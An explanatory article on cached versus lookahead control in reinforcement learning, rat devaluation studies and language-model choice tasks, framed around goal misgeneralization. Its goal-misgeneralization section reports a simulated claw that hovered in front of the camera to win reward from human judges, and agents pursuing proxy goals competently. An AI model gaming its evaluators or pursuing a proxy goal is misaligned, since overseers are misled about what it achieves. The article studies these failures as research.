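# Model-free and model-based computation in AI agents, and what each means for goal generalization

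## Cached choice, lookahead and goals that generalize wrongly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent can choose actions in two broad ways. In model-free, or cached, control, it relies on a stored record of how much reward an action has earned in the past. In model-based, or lookahead, control, it uses a model of its environment to predict what an action would lead to now, then judges the predicted outcome. Psychologists draw a closely related distinction between habits and goal-directed actions in animals. The distinction matters in AI safety when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because that goal may affect its behavior in new situations differently depending on whether the agent uses a stored response or makes a new plan.

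A state *s* is the agent's situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward *r* is a number it receives after acting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from some point onwards, so a dull-looking chess move can have a high value because of what follows it. Researchers usually multiply later reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and V(s) is the value of the state if the agent acts as well as it can from there.

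### Two ways to get a value

A cached controller keeps a number Q(s,a) for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest number. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and lands in a new state *s′*. It then corrects the stored number by a temporal-difference update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent got plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* stored for the new state, minus the value it had expected. The learning rate α sets how far the stored value moves. The agent keeps only this single number, with no record of which outcome produced it. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this "caching" and describe the values as "divorced from the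 outcomes themselves". A policy that ties a response directly to a situation, without using values, is cached in the same sense.

A lookahead controller needs a model with two parts: the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state, and the reward R(s,a,s′) that goes with it. It computes the value when it needs it:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over the possible next states. The controller finds V(s′) by repeating the calculation one step ahead, so it explores a branching tree of futures until it reaches an end or stops early and substitutes an estimate.

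Both formulas estimate the same quantity. Given enough experience and an accurate model, the two controllers pick the same action, and they choose differently only after the world changes. Suppose a robot is at a junction where the left corridor leads to a hatch with a reward of 10 behind it, and the right corridor leads to a hatch with a reward of 6. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, with all stored values starting at 0. On its first trip left, the robot opens the hatch and raises the value of opening it from 0 to 5. The value of turning left stays at 0 because the stored value of opening the hatch was still 0 when the robot made the turn. On the second trip, the value of turning left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. After many trips both ways, the values settle at 9 for turning left and 5.4 for turning right.

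Now someone cuts the left-hand reward to 1 and sets the robot down at that hatch to open it once. A lookahead controller that has recorded the new reward recomputes the value of turning left as 0.9 and goes right next time. The cached controller has lowered its value for the hatch to 5.5, but its value for turning left is still 9. It goes left twice more, which lowers that value to 4.95, and then tries the other corridor. Animal researchers use this difference when they make a food worthless after training and watch whether rats still work for it.

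Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain why a cached controller cannot correct its values as soon as it receives information about a change. A driver with a map who learns that a road is blocked can replan the route home at once. A cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, stored without its components, so the controller cannot remove the part that the roadblock has made false. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, explain that a local edit to a model changes values everywhere, whereas a cached system has to relearn its values through experience.

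Cached control takes very little computation at the moment of choice, since the agent only compares stored numbers. The computation needed for lookahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions available at each step, there are 9,765,625 different sequences of ten actions. A controller that prunes the tree may cut off the branch that mattered, and small errors in the model build up with every simulated step. But Daw and colleagues point out that lookahead makes better use of scarce experience during learning, because one observation immediately affects the computed value of every action that could lead to it.

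Agents often combine model-free and model-based computation. Drummond and Niv mention chess experts, who rely on a general sense of which positions are good in the middle of a game and calculate sequences of moves near the end. A search can also combine the two by looking a few moves ahead and then using cached estimates of how good the resulting positions are.

### Training, computation and the program around the network

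People use "model-free" and "model-based" to describe three different things: whether training used a model of the environment, whether the trained network works out consequences when it chooses, and whether a program around the network runs a search to select its actions. A system can be model-based in one of these senses and model-free in another.

Model-free reinforcement learning gives an agent no explicit model of its environment, but it can still produce an agent that plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. To make the claim testable, they had to define planning without requiring an explicit model. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by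 them when it acts.

Conversely, model-based training can produce a system whose choices look a good deal like cached control. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes planning with a learned model at the moment of action from using the model as a simulator to train a policy. A policy trained in the simulator acts directly, without solving a planning problem when it runs. Zhu also describes Fast-WAM, a system that learns to predict future video frames and actions together. It can skip predicting frames when it acts and still perform competitively with systems that predict them.

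Having a model is a further matter from using one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, its policy encodes a predictive model of the environment. Their method offers the agent either-or goals. Its choice reveals which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices let an outsider reconstruct each transition probability P as an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

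|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0 encodes the probability to within 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to encode such a model. The theorem covers finite environments that the agent observes fully.

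The theorem shows that a general agent's policy contains the model, but Richens and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the agent uses it for planning. Since the method uses only the agent's choices, it would also find a model in an impossibly large table of correct responses.

The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. The post likens the first to model-based reinforcement learning and the second to model-free. A commenter replies that game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar came out of model-free training and still seem fairly goal-directed, and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of cognition. This is a good reason not to infer a system's computation from its training method, but it doesn't show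 that those systems look ahead, because a large network can also extend cached responses to states it has never encountered.

### Where the two could sit in a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop, where some of the model's text calls tools and the results come back as new input. Cached choice and lookahead could each occur at several places in the agent.

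A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain what is needed for both cached choice and lookahead. Zhu observes that a model trained on records of interaction uses the same next-token objective to learn which action comes next and which observation follows an action. The same weights may therefore contain both a tendency to respond in a certain way and the knowledge needed to foresee the result, even if that knowledge plays no part in the response. The knowledge may also be wrong. Zhu cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar interventions.

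A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it produces one token. In a cached forward pass, features of the situation would directly raise the score of a response. In a forward pass with lookahead, the network's activations would represent a later outcome, and that representation would influence the current token. This is latent planning, and it can happen without appearing in the text.

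Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer or act. A trace can list options and predict where each leads, but even a long trace may not predict many steps ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores each candidate action only by its immediate result, and contrasts it with search that simulates several steps. Even when a trace contains many predictions, they may have little effect on the action that follows.

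Finally, the surrounding program can do the searching. In the planner from *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), a language model proposes the K most promising actions at each step, a world model predicts the next state for each, and the language model reads the predictions and picks an action for the program to execute. This takes K + 2 model calls per step. With K at 5, that is seven times as many as ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates reasoning and acting. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, says that search uses the most compute of any option and warns that an ungrounded world model's predictions drift from reality over long simulations.

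*Seer* (2026) moves even more of the work outside the agent's network by attaching a separately trained simulator and evaluator to research agents whose weights stay frozen. The system as a whole looks ahead, regardless of what the frozen network does within each call. If such a system pursued the wrong goal, the fault might lie in the evaluator, and examining only the agent's network could miss it.

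### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. It was pursuing a proxy goal, reaching the end of the level, which had coincided with getting the coin throughout training.

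Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization statistically. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent follows in the new environment. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, which gives the path probability p_agt(τ). The other is a mixture of "devices", policies that optimize nothing in particular, which gives it probability p_dev(τ). The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

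In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as having a capability if a little tuning would bring it out. They do not require the agent to represent a goal, so under their definition a purely cached agent can misgeneralize its goal too.

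Two other failures can be mistaken for goal misgeneralization. In the first, the designers reward the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Human judges rewarded it because this looked like grasping. The coin agent's reward did not have this flaw, but its training levels never separated the coin from the end of the level. In the second, the agent loses competence. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent, without pursuing any other goal.

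Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal to the reward function. The lookahead formula has separate terms for these, P and R, so an agent could have an accurate P and a wrong R. Ngo and colleagues argue that improving such an agent's predictions could make matters worse, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A cached value combines the two in one number. In an agent that relies on cached values, a wrong goal may amount to old responses that familiar cues still trigger, without any prediction of the outcome. A lookahead agent with a wrong goal ought to find routes to that goal that it never practised.

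An agent that runs past a coin fits either description. What change in its surroundings or inside its network would let an observer tell which one is true?

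## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

One way to separate cached from lookahead control is to make a reward worthless after the agent has learned to work for it. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation, and they have used it on rats since the early 1980s. They wanted to settle an old dispute about what an animal learns by pressing a lever for food. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, without becoming part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which outcomes their actions bring about. A hungry rat would behave the same way under either theory. But as Drummond and Niv explain, once the rat stops wanting the food, it should press less if Tolman was right and keep pressing as before if Thorndike was right.

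### Training, devaluation and test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment, and in strict alternation within each session in another.

Adams and Dickinson then devalued one of the foods for each group. They gave the experimental rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control rats an aversion to the free food. A common method is to inject a rat with lithium chloride after it eats, which makes it feel ill. The rats don't press the lever during this phase, so nothing can change a stored link between the lever and pressing.

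Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have connected the lever with the particular food it used to deliver.

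The absence of food during the test matters because a rat that still received pellets could have pressed, tasted a pellet it now disliked, and lowered the cached value of pressing by ordinary trial and error. Pressing without reward also weakens the response, but in both groups, so the evidence is the difference in pressing between them.

Later experiments showed that long training can remove this difference. After brief training (four daily sessions, in Drummond and Niv's example), rats press much less for a devalued food, which psychologists take as a sign of goal-directed action. After extensive training (15 sessions in their example), rats keep pressing, and psychologists call the behavior a habit.

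Brain damage can also change how rats respond to devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, while those with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, are insensitive even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain has two separate controllers, each of which can take over when the other is disabled.

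### Which controller wins

Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets worth 10 or pull a chain for sugar worth 6, and an experimenter then makes the pellets worthless. A lookahead controller predicts that the lever will bring pellets, values them at 0 and pulls the chain on its first choice. A cached controller still has a value of 10 stored for the lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers that value by a tenth, to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.9 (10 × 0.9⁵). The controller switches to the chain after five presses, when the lever's value has fallen below 6. If it learns nothing during the test, the value stays at 10 and it keeps pressing until the test ends.

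Real rats in roughly this situation behave more like the lookahead controller. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which rats used two different actions to earn two different foods and stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. So practice alone doesn't determine which kind of control an animal uses.

Daw and colleagues proposed that both controllers estimate the value of every action, and that the brain uses the estimate from whichever is more certain. In their model, each controller holds a probability distribution over the possible values of an action. A narrow distribution, with a low variance, means that the controller has pinned the value down. The rule for combining them is:

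Q(s,a) = mean of Q_lookahead(s,a), if Var[Q_lookahead(s,a)] < Var[Q_cached(s,a)]

Q(s,a) = mean of Q_cached(s,a), otherwise

The model then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. Uncertainty here means uncertainty about how often an action is rewarded. If a controller has learned with certainty that pressing a lever is rewarded exactly half the time, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, even though the result of each press is unpredictable.

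Lookahead needs less experience than caching, so its value estimates are more certain early in training. With practice, the cached values become more certain too, but lookahead's simulation errors remain. The world can also change in this model, so old observations gradually count for less and neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain.

Suppose that after long training the cached controller has a variance of 0.015 for every action, while lookahead adds 0.01 for each step it simulates. A rat must press a lever and then go to a tray to collect its food. Going to the tray is one step from the food, so lookahead has the lower variance, 0.01, and controls that action. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so lookahead's variance rises to 0.02 and the cached value controls the action instead. After devaluation, this rat should keep pressing the lever but be much less inclined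 to go to the tray.

Balleine and colleagues saw something very similar in an experiment that Drummond and Niv describe. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The evidence from food trays is weaker. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that in the experiment they rely on, the effect was statistically significant only when several groups of rats were pooled.

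The model also accounts for the behavior of rats that worked for two foods. Their experience was spread over more actions, so each cached value had less experience behind it and lookahead kept its early advantage. In simulations, Daw and colleagues captured this pattern, along with the effects of long training and of distance from the food. They aimed to reproduce the pattern of results and did not try to match the exact rates at which rats press.

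In some experiments, rats must taste the devalued food before they will work less for it. The usual explanation is that they need to learn that they no longer like it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the lookahead controller more certain, so that it can override the cached value. If they are right, rats with a disabled caching system shouldn't need to taste the food first, a prediction that would set their model apart from older theories.

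### Adapting to new rewards without looking ahead

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without searching through possible futures. It can store a successor representation, which is a record of the states it can expect to visit later. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the record as a table M with one entry for each pair of states:

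M(s,s′) = E[Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The sum runs over future time steps *t*, and I is 1 when the agent is in state *s′* at that step and 0 when it isn't. E stands for the average over the paths the agent might take under its current policy. Each entry therefore counts expected future visits to *s′*, with later visits discounted. If each state has a reward R(s′), the value of being in state *s* is:

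V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent with this table can compute the correct values immediately after any change to the rewards. When the pellets become worthless, it replaces the 10 with 0, and the value of pressing the lever drops to 0. The agent only multiplies and adds stored numbers, without simulating any steps. But each entry in M summarizes many steps, so a change to one transition can leave much of the table out of date.

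*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that exposes this weakness. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. Suppose A leads to B and then to C, which gives a reward of 10, while D leads to E and then to F, which gives a reward of 6. With γ at 0.9, a successor agent stores 0.81 as the expected discounted visits to C from A, so A is worth 8.1 and, by the same calculation, D is worth 4.86.

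Participants then see only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes. Reward revaluation swaps the rewards, so C gives 6 and F gives 10. Transition revaluation swaps the last images, so B leads to F and E leads to C, but C still gives 10 and F still gives 6. Finally, participants choose between A and D, which they have not seen since the change. D is now the better choice in both cases.

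A cached controller keeps choosing A in both cases, because it has had no new experience of either starting image. A lookahead controller traces both sequences and chooses D. The successor agent chooses D after reward revaluation, since it recomputes A as 4.86 and D as 8.1. After transition revaluation, it has corrected its entries for B and E, but its entries for A still predict C, which still gives a reward of 10, so it chooses A.

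People also tend to adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which fits the successor representation. But a lookahead agent would show the same weakness if it learned transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* therefore also simulates such an agent, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

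That study also uses a third change, policy revaluation, in which a path that used to be the worst becomes the best. A successor agent can fail here even though only the rewards have changed. Its table records where its old choices led, so it contains few expected visits to places the agent had learned to avoid.

### Practice that fails to make habits in people

If enough practice turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same to people. For years, only one experiment had shown this, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Its 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

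*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits through practice. In the first, 74 students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on one side of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which the student could prevent by pressing a foot pedal in time. One group practiced each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the student that it was safe and watched whether they still pressed the pedal when that wrist's signal appeared. The group with more practice was no more likely to do so.

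The second experiment replaced the shock with a loud noise. The third used a task in which researchers tell participants that an outcome has lost its value, and the last two repeated the snack experiment. Extra practice didn't strengthen habits in any of these experiments.

Thirty-three repetitions may be too few. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that practice made no difference to habitual responding, but it suggests that a measurable change might take weeks or months. It adds that the effect of long training doesn't always replicate even in rats. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used another test, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely, then less likely. Across three experiments, participants with three days of practice cut back on pressing as much as those with less practice.

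Two other groups repeated the snack experiment and again found that the length of training made no difference. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained, and both groups concluded that the task can create habits in a single day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that these participants may have been acting towards a different goal from the one the experimenters had in mind. Someone who is full may still want a snack for later, or may press keys because there is nothing else to do.

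To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made the devalued outcome cost participants money. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most people now behaved in a goal-directed way. Participants were more likely to keep working for the devalued outcome if the devaluation had worked poorly on them or they had misunderstood the instructions. When the team reanalyzed data from the two earlier groups, they again found that apparent habits depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

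Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which participants responded habitually when forced to answer quickly, but the same participants were goal-directed when given more time. Practice may therefore create a habit that people can override when they have time to think. An ordinary devaluation test gives them that time, so it would not detect such a habit.

### Habits that store no values

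The framework also assumes that a habit is a cached value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues question this because many psychologists have held that habits form through repetition, whether or not reward follows. Such a habit could form without reinforcement learning.

*The Transmitter's Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* describes a learning signal that would work this way. Called the action prediction error, it is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the animal was expected to take it. If H(s,a) is the strength of a habit, a simple version of the rule is:

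H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[c − H(s,a)]

Here c is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and the update does not include reward. Suppose pressing the lever has a habit strength of 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1. One unrewarded press raises the habit strength to 0.82, whereas the same press would lower a cached value from 10 to 9. The two kinds of habit look alike at the start of a devaluation test, but repeated unrewarded presses weaken the habit based on cached value and strengthen the one based on repetition.

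The two kinds of habit would also need different remedies. In the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Amitai Shenhav explains that relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change a value-based habit. To change a value-free habit, a person has to relearn the behavior itself.

Some evidence from mice supports this. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* reports that researchers found a dopamine teaching signal different from the familiar reward prediction error. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, thinks the signal is responsible for habits and lets an animal fall back on what it has done in the past. His team manipulated the signal and found that it reinforces repeated associations without using value. The finding shows that brains can learn this way, but it doesn't rule out cached values,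 since mice also tend to repeat actions that earned them rewards.

The objection undermines the idea that persistent behavior must come from a high stored estimate of reward. But a value-free habit still differs from lookahead, because it is a stored response that involves no prediction of its outcome.

### A planner that ignores devaluation

Nathaniel Daw helped develop the theory of two competing controllers and, later, a counterexample to the standard reading of devaluation tests. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an agent that chooses only by lookahead and has no cached values. After long training, the agent still presses a lever for food that has made it ill.

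The agent sorts its experiences into contexts, each with its own record of what leads to what. It infers which context it is in from cues, such as whether a lever is present, and from how well events match its predictions. It starts with a bias toward few contexts and adds a new one when an event differs enough from what it predicted.

In one condition, the agent had 30 training trials in which pellets brought pleasure, followed by trials in which they brought illness. It mostly assigned the illness to the existing context, overwriting the earlier prediction of pleasure. When the lever came back, the agent predicted illness and pressed less.

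In the other condition, the agent had 60 training trials. Illness was more surprising because it contradicted a longer record, so the agent more often assigned it to a new context. When the lever came back, the agent inferred that it had returned to the original context, where pellets were still good, so it predicted a pleasant meal and pressed. Over 20 simulations of each condition, devaluation clearly reduced pressing after 30 training trials, but its effect was no longer statistically significant after 60.

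Researchers usually check that devaluation has worked by offering the animal the food directly. Garrett and colleagues' agents passed this check, avoiding the pellets even after long training. The check involved no lever, so it resembled the situation in which they had become ill. An agent can therefore refuse an outcome when offered it directly and still plan competently to obtain it elsewhere.

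The same mechanism explains why rats keep pressing the lever when researchers devalue the food somewhere other than where the rats were trained. It explains other results less well. When researchers devalue food by letting a rat eat its fill, the rat is still full during the test, so it should recognize that circumstances have changed. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why animals keep pressing after the lever has stopped controlling the food, because an agent that inferred a new context would start with no expectation that pressing produces food. Garrett and colleagues think brains probably use cached control as well.

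### What a devaluation test can still establish

The link between lookahead and sensitivity to devaluation has more support than the link between caching and insensitivity. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) gave people a devaluation test and a two-step choice task that separates the two kinds of control. Participants who relied more on lookahead in the choice task also adjusted more to devaluation. The study had only 18 participants, all men, and the researchers excluded four of them from the devaluation test.

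In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested the link with 90 people online. Participants paid one cent per choice for a chance to earn gold or silver coins. The researchers then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless, and stopped showing the results of choices. People who had looked ahead more during training were better at no longer paying for worthless coins. Relying more on model-free learning made no detectable difference.

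This result suggests that people who keep working for a devalued outcome may have weak lookahead and habits of ordinary strength. Gillan and colleagues note that a devaluation test can't distinguish weak lookahead from strong habits. De Wit's group similarly concluded that compulsive patients may fail such tests more because of impaired goal-directed control than because of unusually strong habits.

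A devaluation test is therefore more informative when the agent stops working for the devalued outcome than when it carries on. If it stops before it has had any chance to learn from the test, its choice must depend on stored information about where the action leads. Transition revaluation can then help show whether it looks ahead or relies on a successor representation. If the agent carries on, it may be using a cached value or a value-free habit, but it may also be planning from the wrong context or pursuing something the experimenter didn't devalue. A devaluation experiment on machines would have the same ambiguity, although researchers could also examine and alter the network's internal activity.

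## Psychology tasks given to language models

Researchers can give a language model the same kind of choice task that psychologists give people, by describing the task in text and asking for a decision. One such task, the "two-step task" that Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues published in 2011, distinguishes cached from lookahead control without devaluing any outcome. It does this by using the rare occasions when an action leads somewhere it usually doesn't.

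### A flight to the wrong planet

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, present the task as a story about space travel. In each round, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet otherwise. Two aliens live on each planet, and the player trades with one of them and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning, but the odds of reaching the chosen planet never change.

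Suppose treasure counts as 1 and junk as 0. The better alien on each planet has a value of 0.5, and the others are worth much less. The player takes the ship for planet X but lands on planet Y and gets treasure from the better alien there. With a learning rate of 0.5, that alien's value rises to 0.75. What should the player do next?

A cached controller that credits the treasure to both choices raises the value of ship X from 0.5 to 0.75. Ship Y stays at 0.5, so the controller takes ship X again. A lookahead controller works out where each ship is likely to go:

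Ship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Ship Y: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

The lookahead controller switches to ship Y because the treasure was on planet Y and ship Y is more likely to go there. If the alien had given junk, its value would have fallen to 0.25 and both controllers' choices would have reversed. The cached controller would have switched away from ship X, while the lookahead controller would have stayed with it because it is less likely to go to planet Y.

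| Last round | Cached control | Lookahead control |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Usual planet, junk | Other ship | Other ship |
| Rare planet, treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Rare planet, junk | Other ship | Same ship |

Model-free and model-based computation predict different choices only after rare flights. People usually show a mixture of the two. Reward makes them somewhat more likely to repeat a choice, but its effect also depends on whether the flight was common or rare.

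### GPT-3 and the models of 2024

Binz and Schulz ran the task 200 times, for 20 rounds each, on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. After a rare flight, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship again if the flight had ended in treasure, and more likely to if it had ended in junk. This is the lookahead pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a model-based approach. They also noticed that GPT-3 didn't seem deliberate elsewhere, since it gave the tempting wrong answer to each of three well-known trick questions.

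GPT-3's weights did not change during the task. The prompt listed what had happened on earlier flights, and the list grew each round. A cached response would therefore have to be a tendency, learned in earlier training, to react in a certain way to certain patterns in the list, whereas a rat's habit builds up through practice.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, turned the task into a benchmark and gave it, along with six other psychology experiments, to 35 models. They measured "model-basedness" by fitting an equation to how often a model repeated its choice of ship:

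P(same ship) = b₀ + b₁ × treasure + b₂ × usual + b₃ × treasure × usual

"Treasure" is 1 if the last round brought treasure and 0 if it brought junk. "Usual" is 1 if the ship reached the planet it was meant for and 0 if it didn't. The score is b₃, which measures how much the effect of treasure depends on whether the flight was usual. A purely cached player reacts to treasure the same way after usual and unusual flights, so b₃ is 0. For a lookahead player that repeats its choice 80% of the time when lookahead favors the same ship and 20% when it doesn't, b₃ is (0.8 − 0.2) − (0.2 − 0.8), or 1.2.

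Coda-Forno and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random choice and 1 meant the average person. The proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Models with more parameters tended to score higher, while more training data made no clear difference. Cached and lookahead players earn about the same in this task, so a high score describes how a model chose but is little evidence of how well it did.

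Across five models, asking for written step-by-step reasoning raised model-basedness by about 65%, and asking the model to take a step back and identify the principles involved raised it by about 119%. So at least part of the lookahead pattern depended on what the models wrote before choosing.

### Repeating a choice after it stops paying

The models in these studies are now several generations old. In 2026 experiments that used different tasks, newer models made choices that look much less flexible.

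In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 on a game with two planets. One planet gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and sometimes the odds reversed or became equal. The odds changed once a model had chosen the target planet in at least seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials if it hadn't. The prompt said that the better planet might change several times, and it listed every earlier choice and result. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials with the changes in a fixed order, and another 200 with the changes in a random order.

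All three models repeated a choice more than 93% of the time after a win. After a loss, they switched between 3.5% and 24.1% of the time, depending on the model and schedule, compared with 49.5% for people in an earlier experiment. The results for the random schedule show how differently the models behaved:

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old planet after a reversal | Total wins |
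|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying after a single loss can be sensible. A player who is 90% sure of being on the 80% planet should still be 69% sure after one loss, if we ignore the chance that the odds have just changed. A second loss lowers that to 36%, so the player should leave. People may therefore switch too readily, and Gemini-3 won almost as often as they did. But DeepSeek-V3.2's 27 trials on the old planet are hard to justify this way.

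To see where the rigidity came from, Wang and colleagues fitted a cached-value model with separate learning rates for wins (+1) and losses (−1). For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the fixed schedule, the rate for losses was 0.026, so one loss would lower a value of 0.8 only to 0.75. The rate fitted to people, 0.755, would lower it to −0.56. Gemini-3 learned about equally from wins and losses but almost always took the option with the higher value. When one option was ahead by 0.3, the fitted model for Gemini-3 chose it 90% of the time, and the one for people 60%.

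These fits don't show that the networks store such values. Wang and colleagues treat the fitted numbers as descriptions of behavior, and the numbers change when the model also lets a result affect the value of the planet that the player didn't choose. The task also can't distinguish cached from lookahead control, because each choice leads straight to its result. A cached controller that learns slowly from losses would behave like a lookahead controller that is slow to update its model when the world changes. The language models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not hold when models can write out their reasoning first.

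### Routines after a tool breaks

An agent that uses tools faces a similar problem when a tool stops working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents a series of scheduling tasks across 90 turns and three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure message. The tool descriptions did not indicate which group was reliable, and the reliable group could change without announcement after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye saved each session and continued copies of it under different conditions, including one in which the reliable group stayed the same. Ye ran this procedure 16 times with each of four models.

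Ye counted an agent as following a "single routine" if it used the same set of tool groups on every relevant turn between one change point and the next. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did this in 66% of these periods, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 50% and GPT-5.5 in 9%. When the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite left the new group out on 57% of turns and completed 39% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 left it out on 13% and completed 87%.

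GPT-5.5 often called the reliable group alongside the broken ones. This lowered its score on Ye's main measure, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group in each period. An agent that always splits its calls equally between the reliable group and one broken group scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, after two changes, even though it completes every task. This agent wastes calls but is protected against the next change.

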